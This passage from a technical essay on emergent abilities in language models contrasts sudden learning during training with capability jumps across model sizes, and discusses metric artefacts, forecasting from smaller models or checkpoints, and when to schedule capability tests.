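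The threshold size $N^*$ depends on the training recipe, because changing the number of training tokens changes the constants. It is also very sensitive to the loss threshold $\eta$ when $\alpha_N$ is small. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has $\alpha_N=0.076$ and no $L_\infty$, so lowering $\eta$ by a tenth quadruples $N^*$. An uncertainty in $\eta$ that looks small on a plot of loss can therefore make it impossible to say which of two models, one four times the size of the other, should be the first to have the ability.

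Just above $N^*$, the score is still close to chance because performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The scaling curve bends at $N^*$ instead of jumping, although it could appear to jump if the tested model sizes are far apart.

Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option on the English and Chinese exam questions. This too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, so the bend doesn't come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. A third measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 25%.

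Du and colleagues support the common curve with correlations between loss and score, which were −0.99 or stronger on several benchmarks. These correlations are weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because loss and score both improve during any run. A strong correlation is therefore almost automatic, and it could hide a small constant difference between the sizes. The overlap of the points in the plots is better evidence, though they judged it by eye.

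### What a loss threshold implies for the acquisition time

If a skill appears at a fixed loss $\eta$, then $T^*(N)$ is the number of steps that a model of size $N$ needs to reach that loss. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives this directly. Setting $a\,N^{-0.076}+b\,S^{-0.76}=\eta$ (where $a$ is the constant in their formula, not the exponent of the acquisition time) and solving for the number of steps gives

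$$T^*(N)=\left(\frac{b}{\eta-a\,N^{-0.076}}\right)^{1/0.76}.$$

The term $a\,N^{-0.076}$ is the loss that a model of size $N$ would reach with unlimited steps. If this limit is above $\eta$, the model is capacity-limited and never learns the skill. Suppose the limit is 2.0 for a reference model. The table compares a skill that appears late in training, at a loss of 2.2, with one that appears early, at a loss of 4. Steps in each column are relative to the reference model.

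| Size, relative to the reference model | Loss with unlimited steps | Steps to reach a loss of 2.2 | Steps to reach a loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2.22 | Never | 1.2 |
| ½ | 2.11 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.16 | 0.7 |

Models of every size learn the early skill after a similar number of steps. A 400-fold increase in size reduces that number by only about 40%, a difference that could easily go undetected with checkpoints as widely spaced as those in the induction-head study. Only models above a minimum size learn the late skill. Just above that size, the number of steps needed falls steeply as models grow, then falls more and more slowly. One assumption therefore leads to both similar arrival times for induction heads and a size threshold for exam questions.

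The numbers are only illustrative, because Kaplan and colleagues' formula doesn't fit the first part of training, where induction heads form, and its step counts assume very large batches. A fixed loss threshold also can't explain when the Pythia models learned the names task. The formula gives larger models a lower loss at every step, so they should always reach a threshold sooner, but the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the task later than much smaller ones.

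In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the loss curves of one-layer and deeper networks began to separate only when the deeper networks formed induction heads. If a one-layer model later reached the loss that a two-layer model had when its induction heads finished forming, the one-layer model would still have no induction heads. Equal loss therefore implies equal ability only among sufficiently similar networks. Du and colleagues limited this problem by keeping the type of architecture fixed.

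### Skills that arrive at different points in one run

Scores on the four exam and mathematics benchmarks rose above chance at nearly the same loss, but a model can learn even two parts of one answer at widely separated points in training. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, where they trained a small transformer with 2.42 million parameters on sequences of five-number vectors. A random rotation turned each vector into the next one. Every training example contained pieces of several sequences, each piece between two markers that identified its sequence. The markers changed from example to example, so the transformer had to learn their meaning from the context.

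When a marker reappeared, the network had to resume the marker's sequence where it had stopped. Predicting the first vector requires the marker, because nothing else shows which sequence comes next. Predicting the second is easier, because the first vector shows which rotation applies. The error on the first vector stayed high and then fell sharply after about 15 million training examples when the context held one sequence, and after about 25 million when it held five. The error on the later vectors began falling much earlier. The network's ability to predict the first sequence in a context improved gradually from early in training, with no plateau.

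To find out how the network made these predictions, Daniels and colleagues gave it the marker of the wrong sequence. Its error on the first vector rose sharply at the stage of training where it had fallen with the correct marker, which shows that the network had learned to use the marker. The errors on the later vectors hardly changed, so the network was identifying the sequence from the vectors themselves. In a further analysis, they found that separate circuits handled the two predictions. The same pattern appeared in checkpoints of OLMo, an openly released language model, which could continue a translation before it could reliably start one.

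The loss proposal therefore needs a separate threshold for each skill. Training minimises the average loss over all predictions, and the first vector after a repeated marker contributes little to that average, so two networks could have nearly the same loss even if only one can recall a sequence from its marker. A benchmark that scores complete answers would also miss the earlier skill, because a model that can continue an answer but not begin it gets every answer wrong.

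### Other text, other tokenisers and other seeds

Du and colleagues point out that the threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokeniser they used. Two models that assign a document the same probability predict it equally well, but their losses per token differ if their tokenisers split it into different numbers of tokens. If one tokeniser produces 1,000 tokens and the other 800, a loss of 2.2 nats per token for the first model corresponds to 2.75 for the second. Training on easier text also lowers the loss without making a model better at exams. Du and colleagues suggest testing all models on one public set of text and correcting for vocabulary size.

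They checked their result on Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, by reading losses and scores off published plots for six tests of question answering and common sense. Most points fell on one curve of score against loss. But during the first tenth of its training, while its loss was above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the published plots may have distorted these early points. The difference could also be real, because a larger model reaches a given loss after reading fewer tokens and so has seen rare facts fewer times. In that case, the difference would be largest on questions about rare facts.

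The link between loss and ability can also fail when the test differs from the training text. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=e^{-\ell(y\mid x)},$$

where $\ell(y\mid x)$ is the model's loss on that answer. The pretraining loss is an average over all the training text, and nothing guarantees that the two move together. If the training text contains nothing like the prompt, $\ell(y\mid x)$ measures how well the model generalises, which, as Du and colleagues note, can depend on other factors, including model size. The addition networks of Zhao and colleagues are an extreme case, since they had all learned their training problems but only some could solve longer sums.

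Each of these comparisons used one run per combination of size and training length, except that Biderman and colleagues trained a second copy of every Pythia model on deduplicated text. In the ten-seed Pythia experiments, runs of the same size learned some tasks at very different steps. A benchmark such as MMLU averages over thousands of questions, which hides much of this variation. Its score can therefore follow the loss closely even if the loss poorly predicts whether a particular run has a particular skill.

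## How the emergence debate mixes the two, and what that does to forecasts

Writers on emergent abilities often cite evidence about training runs to support claims about model size, or the other way round. This confusion matters for forecasting because a researcher trying to predict what the next, larger model can do might study smaller models or earlier checkpoints, and the two can lead to different forecasts.

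### Texts that treat the two as one

Barak and colleagues introduce their parity experiments with a paragraph on sudden improvement. They mention tasks that language models solve only above a critical size, then grokking, where a network of fixed size improves as it trains for longer. They describe both correctly and state that their own analysis concerns training time. But because they present both as examples of one phenomenon, a hurried reader could take the parity results as an explanation of why only the larger GPT-3 models can do arithmetic.

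Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, list several possible explanations of jumps across model sizes. These include the formation of circuits, for which they cite Olsson and colleagues, and "phase transitions in loss landscapes", for which they cite the 2022 paper that gave grokking its name. Both cited studies followed networks during training. Steele and Katz call their own results consistent with the phase-transition view, though they add that they tested too few models to be sure. They tested four finished models and no checkpoints, so their results contain no information about training dynamics. Performance also didn't rise with size. The tasks required combining facts from different documents, and when several copies of a model worked together, the one with 8 billion parameters solved 80% of them and an older one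 with 13 billion solved 20%.

Evidence about model size can also be presented as a claim about learning during training. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports on a study of finished models, but the headline and the line below it are about how quickly and how gradually skills develop. The article also describes the arithmetic results as if they came from a single model, saying that when GPT-3 trained with 13 billion parameters, "Suddenly, it could add." But the smaller GPT-3 models are separate networks that never learned to add well, and the scaling curve doesn't show whether the 13-billion-parameter model learned suddenly or gradually.

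In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) deliberately connects sudden learning during training with sudden capabilities across model sizes. He notes that defining emergence by model size requires small models for comparison. If researchers had only ever trained very large models, those models would have the same abilities, but nobody could call the abilities emergent. He therefore looks for emergence in a network's internal dynamics, and counts grokking as another form of it that doesn't depend on scale. He is right that any ability of a finished model must have arisen during its training. But he also concludes from grokking that jumps across scale must have more causes than the number of parameters. Grokking alone can't support that conclusion. He would also need evidence that small models fail for the same reason that a grokking network fails early in its run.

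### Why the mistake is easy to make

The emergence debate mixes sudden learning during training with sudden capabilities across model sizes partly because of its vocabulary. Wei and colleagues first define emergence generally, as quantitative changes in a system producing qualitative changes in its behaviour, and then narrow it to scale. The general definition applies equally well to more training steps, more parameters and more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes abilities that appear as "model size or compute" crosses a threshold. Since doubling either the parameters or the steps doubles compute, a threshold in compute could be a threshold in either.

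Researchers have also had few chances to directly compare changes during training with changes across model sizes. For *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) needed a series of language models with public training data and saved checkpoints, and found only Pythia suitable. Cerebras-GPT had no intermediate checkpoints, and some models in the BLOOM series had only three.

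The "phase transition" analogy fits both sudden learning during training and sudden capabilities across model sizes. Water freezes at 0 °C, but very pure water can stay liquid for a long time below that temperature until a first crystal forms. The freezing point is a temperature and the delay is a time, and neither determines the other. Physicists would therefore not estimate the freezing point from how long one sample took to freeze. A series of models of different sizes is like many samples of water at different temperatures, while a training run is like one sample observed over time.

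### Jumps that come from the metric

The best-known objection to emergent abilities concerns how researchers score the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that a harsh scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into an apparent jump. Their example is arithmetic. Suppose that the loss per token on a task falls as a power of model size:

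$$\ell(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\gamma},$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. The model then gives the correct token a probability of $e^{-\ell(N)}$. If an answer has $m$ tokens, errors are independent and the answer counts only when every token is right, accuracy is

$$A(N)=e^{-m\,\ell(N)}.$$

A milder score is the token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. It is about $m\,(1-e^{-\ell(N)})$. The table shows both scores for five-token answers, with $c$ equal to 1 billion parameters and $\gamma=0.5$.

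| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | 4.8 | 0.00001% |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

Between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the models get 1.6 more tokens right per answer, but accuracy stays below 1%. A small test set can miss even that, because a model with 0.7% accuracy scores zero on a 100-question test about half the time.

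The formula also limits what the metric can explain. Solving it for model size shows that accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over an increase in size of

$$\left(\frac{\ln 10}{\ln (10/9)}\right)^{1/\gamma}\approx 22^{1/\gamma}.$$

The answer length $m$ cancels out, so longer answers move the rise to larger models but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. The rise takes a 480-fold increase in size for $\gamma=0.5$ and a 22-fold increase for $\gamma=1$. The all-or-nothing metric can therefore produce the long flat stretch, but a steep rise also requires a loss that falls quickly with size.

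With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c$ chosen to match the middle value, the formula gives accuracies of 0.6%, 8% and 78% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, compared with actual accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80%. A smooth curve fits this much-cited jump well, although three data points are a weak test of a formula with two free constants. The exponent is about twelve times the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for the loss on ordinary text. Even if the improvement is smooth, something must make the loss on this task fall much faster than the overall loss, and the argument about metrics doesn't explain what.

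Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the correct answers had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the edit distance between the models' answers and the correct ones fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

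Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the BIG-Bench tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed there appeared under one of two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a point when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Several of LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice metric with the Brier score, which is continuous. They also created jumps on purpose. For example, small image classifiers improved smoothly with size but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the score required several images in a row to be right.

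The two largest GPT-3 models in these results differ 26-fold in size, so there could be an abrupt change between them even if edit distance appears to change steadily. The paper also warns that a search through many combinations of tasks, metrics and model families will find some jumps by chance. The warning is fair, but the paper's figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to about 88,000 combinations, not the million it gives.

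### What the argument covers

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes "as a function of model scale", so their argument is about model size. An appendix distinguishes emergent abilities, which occur across a family of models, from grokking, which occurs within a single model. The appendix doesn't discuss plateaus in training on fresh data. These plateaus lack grokking's gap between training and test performance, so they are easier to confuse with emergence across sizes than grokking is.

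The same formula works for a single run if the number of steps replaces the number of parameters. A model whose loss per token falls smoothly during training will get almost no five-digit answers right for a long time and then improve quickly, so a jump in accuracy between two checkpoints can come from the metric. The plateau on a sparse parity can't come from the metric, because the answer is a single bit and the loss, which is continuous, also stays flat.

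### Replies to the metric argument

Wei and colleagues had considered the objection a year earlier. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved at small sizes, where accuracy was still near chance. But they called metrics without partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues respond by comparing metrics on LaMDA. Multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, because it depends only on which option has the highest probability.

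That answer doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues found that the probability of the correct option on exam questions stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and the addition runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments still fell into two clusters when scored without a cut-off. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics and one-step predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that language models might display genuine emergent abilities, and write that only some of the claimed ones appear to be illusions.

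Jason Wei replies that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. This is a good reason to report accuracy, but forecasters can extrapolate loss instead. In the table above, a forecaster who had tested only the two smallest models would have two accuracies close to zero and two clearly different losses. A straight line through those losses on logarithmic axes gives the accuracy of the larger models exactly, because the example assumes a power law. Real losses will follow a line less closely.

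Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objects that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable. The formula does give a prediction for answers that must match exactly, if the loss per token is known at several model sizes. Li's objection still holds for other scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the metric argument and uses continuous internal measurements, but still reports discontinuous behaviour. A discontinuity in small networks doesn't show whether the jumps between GPT-3 models were real.

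Berti and colleagues propose a test for emergence that doesn't rely on benchmark curves. Following the complexity researchers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they call an ability convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it and changing the mechanism changes the behaviour. An abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test. Researchers can apply it to one network at one moment, without comparing model sizes or training steps, but for the same reason they can't use it to predict when the next model will have the ability.

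### Three inferences that need another premise

The parity experiments show that a network can go from guessing to full accuracy with no warning in its loss. Jumps between language models have the same cause only if the smaller model would learn the skill with more steps and the acquisition time crosses the training budget somewhere in the series. How often this happens depends on the training recipe. In a hypothetical series, the largest model is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and acquisition time falls with model size $N$ as $N^{-0.2}$. For the smallest model, the acquisition times of many skills are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis over eight powers of ten, with its training budget in the middle. About 8% of the acquisition times then cross the budget within the series if every model gets the same number of steps, and about 45% do if steps grow in proportion to size.

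The opposite inference goes from smooth scaling curves to gradual learning during training. It assumes that the score doesn't average over several separate events. Suppose models learn each digit of a five-digit sum in a separate, sudden transition, and four models of increasing size finish training able to produce none, one, three and five of the digits. Their edit distances are 5, 4, 2 and 0, which looks like steady progress across sizes, although no model learned gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues' result on GPT-3 is compatible with sudden learning in all four models.

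A skill that appears suddenly during training can still be easy to predict across model sizes if the time needed to learn it changes regularly with size. People who worry about surprises sometimes reason that if skills appear suddenly in a run, nobody can predict which model size will have them, but this would follow only if learning times varied irregularly with size. Suppose that a model with 100 million parameters learns a skill after 10,000 steps and one with 1 billion learns it after 6,300. The trend gives about 2,500 steps for a model with 100 billion. If each measured time has an error of about 20%, the forecast could be off by a factor of about two, which is still accurate enough to predict that a model of that size trained for 100,000 steps will have the skill. The method fails when no small model ever learns the skill, because then there are no times to extrapolate. A skill that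 only larger models have the capacity to learn can therefore come as a surprise even if they learn it gradually.

### Smaller models and earlier checkpoints as predictors

Biderman and colleagues tried to predict which training passages the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize, which matters when the data include private information. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They compared forecasts from smaller, fully trained models with forecasts from earlier checkpoints of the same model. When comparing checkpoints, they looked only at the first 23 million training sequences, which all the checkpoints had already read.

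When either kind of predictor flagged a passage, the largest model had usually memorized it. For example, the largest model memorized 96% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model memorized. But recall, the share of the largest model's memorized passages that the predictor flagged, was low. Recall matters more here than avoiding false alarms, because a missed passage could leak private data from an expensive finished model, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. The table orders some of the predictors by their compute as a share of the full 12-billion-parameter run, calculated from model sizes and token counts.

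| Predictor | Share of the full run's compute | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 billion parameters, finished | 8% | 0.51 |
| 1.4 billion, finished | 12% | 0.55 |
| 12 billion, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.50 |
| 2.8 billion, finished | 23% | 0.66 |
| 12 billion, after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.58 |
| 6.9 billion, finished | 58% | 0.80 |
| 12 billion, after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.71 |
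| 12 billion, after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.92 |

Biderman and colleagues found that, from about 10% of the full compute upwards, a smaller finished model predicted better than a checkpoint of a larger model trained with the same compute. At very small budgets, the larger models predicted better. They don't recommend either method as a guarantee, since neither reached high recall with little compute. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

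The single-skill formulas derived earlier may explain why smaller models did well. For $a=0.2$, cutting size tenfold reduces progress on a time-limited skill much less than cutting the steps tenfold. Suppose a large model's skill follows the logistic curve from a thousandth of full strength to half strength at the end of its run. A model a tenth of its size, trained for the same number of steps, ends at 7% of full strength and uses a tenth of the compute. The large model's checkpoint at the halfway point is at only 3%, after using half the run's compute. The small model has this advantage only if it has enough capacity for the skill. For a capacity-limited skill, only the large model's checkpoint can give a warning, because it has the full model's size from the first step.

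Memorization differs from most skills because each passage is a separate fact, and a checkpoint can't have memorized text the model hasn't read. Biderman and colleagues suggest placing sensitive passages early in the training data so that the first checkpoints can show whether the model is memorizing them. The exact-match rule may also lower recall, because passages a small model has nearly memorized count as not memorized, but Biderman and colleagues report that their conclusions don't depend on the choice of threshold.

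Newer forecasts that rely on finished models alone are no more secure. Steele and Katz fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against size and estimated that multi-step reasoning has a threshold of about 50 billion active parameters. The curve has four adjustable constants, and they fitted it to three of their own models, with 8 to 13 billion active parameters, and one value from earlier literature for a model with 70 billion. They call the estimate highly speculative. Berti and colleagues list several methods for predicting emergent abilities, including proxy tasks, fitted curves, mappings from loss to performance, and monitors that detect grokking during pretraining. A grokking monitor might show that one run is about to generalise, but a forecast for a model ten times larger would also need data on how the timing of generalisation changes across several sizes.

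### When to run tests

Forecasts matter most for abilities that developers don't want to discover after release. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning, and Wei and colleagues discuss "emergent risks" such as deception and the production of harmful content. Developers could schedule tests for such abilities by growth in training compute, by calendar date or by the checkpoints of each run, and each schedule can miss abilities in different ways.

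Suppose a developer tests whenever compute has grown fourfold since the last test. Within one run, compute grows in proportion to steps, so the last two tests fall at a quarter of the run and at the end. A skill on the logistic curve rises from 10% to 90% over a 1.93-fold increase in steps, so there is about an even chance that the whole rise happens between two tests. Sharper transitions would nearly always fall between them. A compute schedule can also fail to trigger a test at all. In the earlier example, a 10-billion-parameter model lacked a skill that a 300-million-parameter model had after an eighth of the compute, because the smaller model had trained on more tokens. If the developer had tested the larger model first, the smaller one would not have triggered a test, because it used less compute. Recording parameters and tokens separately would avoid this problem.

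New abilities can also appear with little or no extra training compute. Wei and colleagues describe a way of training models to follow instructions that at first helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. After training on human feedback, a 1.3-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger ones in human ratings on many uses. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps, which requires no further training, improved reasoning only at around 100 billion parameters. Tests scheduled by pretraining compute would miss all of these changes, while tests at regular calendar intervals would eventually find them.

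Tests scheduled by calendar are poorly matched to a run's progress, though. In a 90-day run with a cosine schedule, the first 30 days supply 61% of the run's total learning rate, the next 30 days 33% and the last 30 days 6%. If progress follows the learning rate, even the first monthly test would come after most of the learning, and the last two would find little change. Testing each time the accumulated learning rate grows by a fixed factor would catch more of the transitions. If the accumulated learning rate grows 1.93-fold while a skill rises, a factor below 1.93 guarantees at least one test during the rise.

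Tests at saved checkpoints solve the spacing problem but require more compute. Biderman and colleagues estimate that running a model on a piece of text takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Running seven checkpoints over the whole training set would therefore have taken more compute than training the model, so they used only the first 64 tokens of each sequence. Tests for dangerous abilities use far fewer tokens, but they can require many human hours. Even frequent tests can miss a skill that improves as sharply as the idealised four-bit parity. For such a skill, the developer would need a measure that changes during the plateau, such as the growth of the relevant weights, and for most abilities nobody has found one.

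Checkpoint tests on several model sizes also provide the acquisition times needed to forecast the next size. Tests of finished models can't provide those times. Even a clear result is weak evidence when there is only one run per size. If 20% of runs at a given size would learn a skill, a single pilot run has an 80% chance of missing it, and the full-scale run could still learn it because it will start from different random weights.
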